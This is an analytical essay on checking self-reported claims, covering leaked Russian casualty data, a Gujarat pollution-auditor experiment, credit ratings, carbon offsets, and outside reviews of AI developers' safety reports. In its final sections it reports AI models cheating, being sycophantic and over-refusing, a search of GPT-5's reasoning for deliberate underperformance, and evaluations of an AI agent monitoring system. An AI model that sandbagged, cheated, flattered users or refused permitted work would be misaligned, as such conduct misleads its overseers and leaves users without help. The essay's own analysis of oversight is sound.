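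Meduza's *Western analysts say Russia is on track to losing 50,000 soldiers* (2026) warned about a related problem in February. Analysts were multiplying the number of names on the list by 1.76, a ratio based on figures from summer 2025. But volunteers had become better at finding names over the previous year, and since late 2024 Russian courts had been declaring large numbers of missing soldiers dead, including men lost in earlier years. Both changes exaggerated how bad 2025 was relative to previous years. Every estimate that used the multiplier had the same error, no matter how many institutes published one. Meduza's own figure of no more than 600 deaths a day now looks too low, since the leaked registry has more than 19,000 for May 2025 alone.

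A source with separate access to the facts is worth more than several that reuse the same list. Eckel reports in *More Than 700,000 Russian Soldiers Killed In Ukraine War* that Dutch military intelligence estimated more than 500,000 Russian dead by the end of 2025. That estimate is close to the new figure. But intelligence agencies rarely publish their evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much of it the Dutch gathered themselves.

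The hackers support Ukraine, so they had a motive to inflate Russian deaths. Their first count of about 450,000 included civilians, and a BBC journalist, Olga Ivshina, found infants and elderly people labelled as servicemen, according to UA.News' *Researchers identify more than 285,000 dead Russian servicemen*. Leaked papers can also be altered. Radford and colleagues mention American intelligence documents from 2023 in which somebody had apparently changed the figures to make Russia's losses look smaller. Rosstat admitted that hackers had attacked its servers but denied that any data had leaked.

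Journalists settled whether the hacked database was genuine by matching individual records. The database has no names, but it includes dates of birth and death and death certificate numbers. A Bulgarian news report, *Хакери разкриха*, says that Mediazona found 95% of the people on its named list in the database. These included people whose names Mediazona had not yet published, so the hackers could not have copied them from the public list. Mediazona also found 97% of the certificate numbers that courts had cited in their rulings. The courts and grieving families had no part in the hack and no reason to help the hackers.

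Shukiurov (2026), in *Rosstat leaks*, made a different check and found that the database's total deaths for 2023 and 2024 nearly matched Rosstat's published figures. Matching totals are weaker evidence than matching individual people, because a forger could relabel ordinary deaths as military ones without changing the total. Shukiurov also counted more than 490,000 war deaths, the same as Mediazona and Meduza. Since both counts come from the same stolen file, their agreement suggests that the file was read correctly but is not further evidence that it is genuine.

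Checking each item also protects a count against sabotage. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 100,000 Russian soldiers confirmed dead in Ukraine war* (2025) reports that trolls and people linked to the Russian state have sent Mediazona invented obituaries to discredit its list. One showed a soldier called Ilya Moskovtsev with Elon Musk's face. The RAF would have needed the same kind of check to discover that the nine Dorniers it counted were a single aircraft.

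Matching can also help to estimate how many people are on neither list. If the named dead were a random sample of all Russian dead, the registry would contain about 95% of the total, which would be about 516,000 (490,000 divided by 0.95). But families who post an obituary have usually received confirmation of the death, so a man on one list is more likely than average to be on the other. A soldier whose body has not been recovered is probably on neither, so the estimate is too low. Mediazona has documented more than 160,000 soldiers reported missing since 2023, and has found fewer than one in ten of them alive.

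To include men whose deaths had not yet reached the records, Mediazona and Meduza used a method that insurers and epidemiologists use to estimate unreported events. Fakti.bg's *New Estimate Reveals Scale of Russian Losses* (2026) reports that the margin of error is large and almost all of it concerns the last 12 months. The count of 490,000 registered deaths is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of 720,000.

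A government can also publish a record of its losses that outsiders can check. Azerbaijan restricted information during its 44-day war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, but eight months after winning, it released a list of 2,906 dead soldiers. Karlinsky and Torrisi (2023), in *The Casualties of War*, estimated from death statistics that 3,121 more Azerbaijani men aged 15 to 49 had died that year than expected, with a range of 2,319 to 4,071. The ages also matched, as the median on the list was 24 and the excess was largest among men aged 20 to 24. The death statistics came from the same government, and the range is so wide that the list could omit several hundred names and still be consistent with the estimate. But Azerbaijan had less reason to hide its dead because it had won, and any family that had lost a son could check the list for his name.

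## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment and related evidence

Archives, leaks and enemy records often expose a false account years too late to help the people who relied on it. An auditor can check an account as soon as it comes out, but in most industries the organisation being checked chooses and pays the auditor. The best test of whether this arrangement corrupts audits, and whether a different one can fix them, is a two-year experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

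### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit organisation that helped pay for the experiment. In response, the state's High Court required the more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution in the plant's waste water and air, and send its report to both the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

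Although the rules looked strict, a plant could choose an audit firm known for leniency and make payment depend on the result. Audit teams needed qualified staff and had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify a firm that filed false reports.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The price alone doesn't prove this, since audit firms also worked as consultants and might have sold audits at a loss to win consulting work.

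The manufacturers also saw little value in the audits. They complained that the board never used the reports, and they went to court to end the programme. In 2010 the High Court ruled against them and ordered the board to use the data, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

### The experiment

The researchers and the board studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants in each region, 233 in all, for a new system in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

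- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year. This was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of one of these *backchecks* but not when it would happen.
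- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The second-year scale kept the average fee at 45,000 rupees, so rewarding accuracy did not raise the total bill.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants that had hired their own auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants across both groups.

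### What the auditors reported

Auditors hired by the plants reported 93% of airborne-particle readings as within the legal limit, and 73% as in a narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Backchecks found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. If the plants had been cutting pollution just enough to comply, the backcheck readings would also have clustered just below the limit. Backchecks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a figure within the limit without measuring anything.

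The pattern also held for water pollution. The table combines eight pollutants, using Duflo and colleagues' estimates for the end of the second year.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| False compliance | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

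The new system therefore reduced false compliance by about 80%. The last row assumes that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it. Under the old system, a regulator who knew that 56% of all readings were within the limit could be only 66% sure that a reading passed by an auditor was, so the audit added little. Under the new system, the regulator could be 92% sure.

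Some false reporting remained. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while backchecks found 14% there.

Plants may have caused some of the gap under the old system by running their pollution controls properly on audit days, since they knew those dates in advance but had no warning of backchecks. An honest auditor would then have measured unusually clean output, much as in the Volkswagen case. But plants had at least as much reason to do this under the new system, where most of the gap disappeared.

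The most persuasive evidence comes from firms that worked under both systems at the same time, as 15 of the 34 did in the second year. Over the two years, readings from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired the firm themselves. The improvement therefore did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors. Having more money to spend on careful work can't explain it either, since better-paid auditors could have spent that money at all their plants. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the backcheck from each audit reading, gives a similar result, but it uses far fewer readings and is not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

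### How the plants responded

Plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30 and an average of 191 in the backchecks. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that ran the experiment, gives the overall reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

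A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group influence this result. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them, because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, because the board seldom punished small violations severely. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up over 70% of the board's actions when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% when they found it below one and a half times the limit.

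The new system also didn't get more plants to file reports. About three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, even though they could in principle be closed for it. Duflo and colleagues think the plants that didn't file under the old system included some especially dirty ones. Honest auditors can only correct reports that are filed, so someone else has to notice the missing ones.

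The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They call these estimates far from definitive, partly because they counted only what the plants spent on pollution-control equipment, not the cost of running it.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment tested all four parts together because there were too few plants to test each separately. Two comparisons give hints about individual parts. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy pay began. After a recent backcheck, auditors also became more accurate at plants that had hired them directly. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else could explain the results.

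Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who get higher fees but no backchecks can pocket the extra money and still invent the readings. Backchecks are weak if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. And a randomly assigned auditor who gets only 24,000 rupees can't afford to take the samples. In the inspection inequality, the flat fee reduced an auditor's gain from a false report, and the backchecks raised the chance of detection.

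The development blog gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man and questioned the need for a long, expensive trial to show that auditors do better when the firms they audit don't select and pay them. It added that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works, such as school buildings. The direction of the result was predictable, but the size of the effect was not, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no market for third-party audits in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. The blog also credited the study with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board.

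It is less certain how well the result would carry over to other settings. The plants were all in one state, and roughly nine in ten of those that filed audits were textile factories. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. The method also relied on a second team being able to measure the same pollutant at the same outlet soon after the first.

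### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it also needed the High Court's permission and took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. According to J-PAL, plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. Who pays may matter much less if the plant can't vary the fee, withhold it or switch auditors.

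Gujarat did not keep the backchecks. In 2019 3ie found that officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and had not hired anyone to repeat readings on site. A former official said the board had adopted the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. J-PAL's case study, updated in 2022, says that the board integrated the tested reforms into its strategy but doesn't mention that the backchecks are missing. A reader could easily assume that Gujarat now has the system that cut false reports by 80%, and research organisations also have an interest in how readers see their work. No experiment has shown what random assignment and fixed fees achieve there without backchecks.

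CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the national auditor, examined audit reports on 26 units, including power stations and refineries, for 2017 to 2019. The air pollution data in the reports did not match the board's inspections or the readings from continuous monitors. Only six reports included a figure for a plant's total pollution, and five of those figures were wrong. The chapter doesn't report whether the mismatches favoured the plants, and these units were mostly much larger than those in the experiment, so the findings are not evidence that the old dishonesty has returned. They do suggest that nobody was using the reports carefully. The board had also lost 223 posts in 2018, although the number of permits it had granted more than tripled between 2008 and 2020.

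Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but had not adopted them by 2019. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from checking their own earlier work or any project in which they have a financial interest. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also refer to audits that a project's owner assigns, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises gaps in the rules' transparency and in how they divide authority.

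Some of the same researchers have since run other pollution trials in India. In Surat, a pollution permit market, which relies on continuous monitors, cut participating plants' emissions by 20% to 30%. In the state of Maharashtra, they tested public star ratings based on the government's own measurements. Neither trial tested auditors' incentives.

### Credit ratings paid for by either side

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for ratings of corporate bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974, so for about four years only Moody's had an obvious reason to please issuers.

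Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P began charging issuers in July 1974. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

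But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since the old S&P ratings could have been too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to those paid by investors. When they were more optimistic about a company, it tended to earn higher profits later. The proposed explanation is that companies tell more to agencies they have hired.

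Both findings could be true, since an agency may learn more from its clients and also be more generous to those that pay the most. Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies that suggest such generosity. One, by John Griffin and Dragon Tang (2011), compared two teams at a single agency. The team that monitored complex mortgage-related securities after they had been rated judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other, by Günter Strobl and Han Xia (2011), found that the gap between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings of the same companies was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

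Charging investors for ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an investor who owns a bond wants its rating to be high, and one who is betting that its price will fall wants it to be low. Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li tested this with graduate business students acting as rating analysts (*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The students gave higher ratings when an important client owned the company's securities, and lower ones when the client was betting against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. Students aren't professional analysts, but the concern also applies to real agencies. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, for falsely saying that it did not know whether its clients owned the securities it rated or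 were betting against them.

Gujarat's central pool avoided both problems because the auditor's pay did not depend on anyone liking the result.

### Company accounts after Enron

After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act and later SEC rules also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so, and companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

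It is hard to say how much the new oversight improved audits. The reforms were national rather than randomly assigned, so better accounts after 2002 could also reflect the shock of the scandal or harsher penalties for executives. There is also no simple equivalent of a backcheck, because a second auditor can recount the cash, but profits depend on judgments such as whether customers will pay their bills.

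Gujarat's old system offers some indirect evidence about rotation, since false reporting was widespread even though an auditor could serve the same client for only three years. If clients choose the replacement and nobody repeats the work, a firm about to lose one client has good reason to show the next that it is lenient. Rotation may still be useful for company accounts, where a new auditor might find what a predecessor missed and an oversight body can investigate both.

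### The case for letting clients choose

The main arguments for letting clients choose their auditors concern expertise, access and reputation. Expertise is a concern in finance because a new auditor needs time to understand a large company's books, and randomly assigning auditors every year would waste that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases, which would let the auditor learn the business without letting the company decide who stays.

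The study of default predictions gives some support to the argument about access. But auditors can also get information without a client's goodwill. India's 2025 rules give auditors working for the government the right to enter a site, collect samples and obtain documents. Legal powers work best when the auditor knows what to ask for, so they are probably a better substitute for goodwill when testing what a factory discharges than when auditing a company whose important information is in its employees' heads.

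According to the argument from reputation, an auditor that approves false accounts will eventually lose everyone's trust, and its approval will become worthless to clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, tested this using backchecks of 17 audit firms that plants had hired under the old system. Fifteen of the firms reported too little pollution on average, the worst by one and a half standard deviations, but a few firms were accurate and stayed in business.

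Audit firms at the 75th percentile of accuracy seemed to charge 12% more per audit than those at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. Clients of the more accurate firms also received about a fifth fewer costly penalties, even after the researchers adjusted for the pollution the board had previously found at each plant. The researchers think that cleaner plants hired reputable auditors to signal to the board that they would comply.

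Reputation therefore supported a small market for honest audits, but most plants could still buy a flattering audit. The head of the board said it knew which auditors were good and which were bad. Under the theory of unraveling, the board should then have treated hiring a bad auditor as an admission of guilt. But it accepted reports from both, and plants that chose lenient auditors were not penalised enough to make them stop.

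### Claims that nobody can measure again

Audits of carbon offsets cannot be checked by repeating a reading. A company buys credits from a project, such as one that protects a forest, to compensate for its emissions. The project's developer hires an auditor to confirm the benefits, and a registry such as Verra, the largest, certifies the credits. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), the legal scholar Cynthia Giles argues that auditors may unconsciously interpret evidence in their clients' favour.

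Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, write that more than 80% of issued credits might not represent real reductions. They examined 95 Verra projects that earlier studies had found to overstate their benefits significantly, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). Because they chose projects with known problems, their sample can't show how often auditors get it wrong. In *Beyond the Headlines*, Verra, whose business depends on people trusting those auditors, disputes one of the studies Giles and Coglianese rely on. It also says they misunderstand auditing when they argue that auditors chosen by developers can't be independent.

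The reforms that worked in Gujarat would help less with forest carbon offsets. An auditor has to judge whether a forest would have survived without the project and whether it will still be standing in several decades. Giles and Coglianese say no measurement can demonstrate either, according to Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*. A registry could assign auditors at random and pay them a flat fee, which would remove the reward for leniency. But it could not pay them for accuracy, because it has no true figure to compare with their answers. A second auditor might agree with the first only because both made the same optimistic assumptions. Outside evaluators who judge whether an AI model is safe, often on terms agreed with its developer, face a similar problem when their conclusions go beyond what a repeated test can check.

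## AI developers' safety reports and what outside reviewers found

AI developers usually release a model with a *system card*, which describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Some also write *risk reports*, in which they use tests and other evidence to argue how dangerous their models are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

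The developer writes both documents and chooses the tests. Readers can't see which tests it ran but didn't report. They often can't repeat the ones it describes, because publishing exam questions about biological weapons would be dangerous and would let later models learn the answers. Readers also have no access to some of the models. For example, Anthropic's August report covers Model 2, which the company has no plans to release.

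In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls the most serious thing in the document. These admissions did not flatter the company, so they are easier to believe than its assurances. But as with the confession in the Williamson case, they don't make the claims around them more credible.

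### What a reader would need to know

A test score means little without an explanation of how the developer got it. A model might fail a biology exam because it lacks the knowledge, or because the testers gave it no search tool and only one attempt. To address this problem, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, campaign groups and AI companies and proposed a reporting standard called STREAM, starting with chemical and biological tests. Under the standard, developers should explain what a test measures and why that matters for the threat, how they drew out the model's best performance, how people perform on the same questions, and how the result affected their decisions.

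STREAM makes it easier to judge the tests in a report, but it can't reveal tests the developer left out, so a developer could meet such a standard and still mislead. A registry like the one for drug trials could reveal the missing tests.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The summer 2025 edition found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. One of the expert graders complained that even these companies rarely explained how a given test related to the risk. The index relies mostly on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a low grade can mean poor safety work or just poor reporting of it. A high grade is also uncertain, because the graders cannot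 check the published accounts against a fuller record.

### Choosing the best of 27 scores

The clearest measurements of selective reporting in AI concern a popularity ranking rather than safety tests. On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings, and developers advertise high rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues showed that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

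Luck alone gives such a developer an advantage. If 27 versions are equally good and chance shifts each one's score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value. A developer that tests one version and publishes whatever score it gets does not get this advantage. Singh and colleagues checked that chance matters in practice by submitting two identical copies of one model, and the copies received different scores.

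Real versions differ in quality, though, so a developer that picks the one with the highest score will usually get a better model as well as a luckier score. Part of the gain is therefore real, but a reader can't tell how much without seeing the other 26 scores.

Private testing also gave developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%. In their experiments, training on such data more than doubled a model's performance on the kind of questions Arena users ask.

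LMArena disputed several of the figures and the charge of unfairness. It replied that any developer could submit more models, that it had described its private testing publicly since March 2024, and that showing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. But it agreed to change how it chose which models to show voters. Critics of the study could also point out that several of its authors worked for Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking. That is a reason to examine the estimates of how much the practice distorted scores, but it casts little doubt on the private testing itself, which LMArena acknowledged.

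A developer's published score may not apply to the model it releases. In April 2025 Meta announced that a version of Llama 4 had come second in LMArena's ranking. The announcement disclosed that this was an experimental version tuned for conversation, but the version released for download was different. When the downloadable version entered the ranking, it came 32nd. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

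Safety tests reverse the incentive, since a developer would like its model to score badly at designing a virus. A company could try several ways of prompting the model and report the weakest result, the reverse of what Meta did. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Unlike the Arena, safety tests usually have no outside operator that logs every attempt.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best released model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The fear is that a model that can do researchers' jobs could speed up dangerous work, including the development of more powerful AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, examined Anthropic's argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

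Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. All 16 employees would have ticked that box whether they put the chance at 1% or at an alarming 40%, so the survey could not distinguish between the two.

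Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they had meant, and reported afterwards that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It didn't question the employees who had given reassuring answers, so the follow-up could correct only answers that were too worrying. METR saw summaries of the exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure, but thought that people might feel more pushed towards a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey.

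The survey's wording was biased in the same direction. Staff were told that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and in the key table they answered questions about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, since its own experiments had shown that software developers are bad at estimating the effect of AI on their work.

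METR's reviewers could say this because they had seen more than the public. Anthropic gave them the list of survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring whether research was speeding up. They also used material from their review of an earlier report, when they read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

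The correspondence revealed an error that nobody could have discovered from the risk report. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person had been "clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not give an answer.

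METR then wrote two reviews. The original covered the report as it stood on 27 April 2026, and the second took account of corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. The second review no longer made two of the original's criticisms. One concerned the missing answer, which METR had rated a significant issue. The other, a minor one, was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements but the report had left out that word, which slightly overstated how much the survey ruled out. METR published both reviews, listed the differences and advised readers to use the original. The second review's summary reports no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but its appendix describes both criticisms.

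METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, as did the model's months in public use without any credible sign that it was automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer can therefore endorse a developer's conclusion while finding the argument for it inadequate, and a headline that reports only the agreement leaves out the more useful finding.

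One of METR's objections was that Anthropic's survey asked whether a model could replace a researcher entirely. If AI ran all the experiments and people only set the direction, research might still accelerate dramatically, but the survey would not have detected it.

### Just under the line

By August, Anthropic was watching for that kind of acceleration and had set a threshold for it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when AI systems help build better AI systems.) Before reaching it, Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development.

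The public version of the August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

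The public sentence matched the company's best estimate but was still misleading, because a reader would take it to mean that the threshold was some way off. Checking only whether it matched the internal figures would not have caught the problem.

The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes an "updated threshold" for the automation of AI research among the changes since February. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, and METR had criticised the earlier focus on full automation. But a company that can redefine a threshold while measuring its own progress towards it has some of the freedom that drug companies had before trial registration. Readers need the old wording, the new wording and the date of the change.

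METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold by that date. Both findings can be true because the threshold was meant to give warning before the danger arrived. The disagreement over the threshold matters because crossing it was meant to trigger stronger precautions. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed, in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi.

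The review drew on a larger investigation METR carried out between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, staff surveys, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews. It declined a few requests as too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so unlike the backcheckers in Gujarat, it checked records instead of repeating measurements.

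Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence, an index that combines many test scores, had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal polls, staff estimated that their own work had sped up about 12 times on average. METR gave this little weight. Faster individual work may not speed up model improvement by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

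METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. It could tell the public that passages were missing and whether its findings depended on them, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

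Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This is weaker corroboration than it sounds, because METR used Anthropic's data and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected figures, did analysis and commented on the work. A mistake in the data would have misled both organizations.

The company's interest is also hard to determine. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. News that Anthropic's AI is helping to build better AI could excite investors as well as alarm regulators, so the company's agreement that research is speeding up isn't simply a statement against its own interest.

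### Tests by rivals and partners

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed. This was closer to the rivalry that the theorists recommend. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, OpenAI tested two Claude models, and both companies published their results that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. It found some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in every model from both companies except o3. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts, so they made few false statements but were often unhelpful.

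Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, so its praise is more credible. The companies' criticisms of each other are less credible, although either company could have rebutted a false one by rerunning the test. Both warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, since each knew its own models much better than its rival's. Both also gained from looking responsible. Neither gave the other its internal files, so the exercise could show how released models behaved but not what either company had left out of its reports.

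METR has also evaluated many models in partnership with their developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used an AI system to search GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and concluded that this was unlikely. The search also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to establish that the results were not misleading. Its answers increased METR's confidence, so part of the assurance came from the company whose model was being tested.

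### Who chooses, who pays and who can redact

Each developer chooses its own reviewers. METR takes no payment for this work, so it doesn't depend on the kind of fee that made Gujarat's auditors lenient. But companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and it could not do most of its reviews without their consent. A reviewer that upsets a developer may lose the chance to do the next review. Nothing in METR's conduct suggests that it holds back for this reason, and it publicly contradicted Anthropic on the threshold. A newer or less well-known organisation might find it harder to contradict a developer publicly.

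Companies can also decide whether a review takes place. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, can ask for an external review but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

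Anthropic could veto the whole of METR's review of its February 2026 report. It had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered the August report. Anthropic removed nothing from either review, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its feedback. An unused veto can still affect what reviewers write, and readers would never hear of a blocked review unless the reviewers were free to mention it. METR had secured permission to say publicly that its review was under way.

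OpenAI's first pilot placed tighter limits on what could be published. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account of the findings, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

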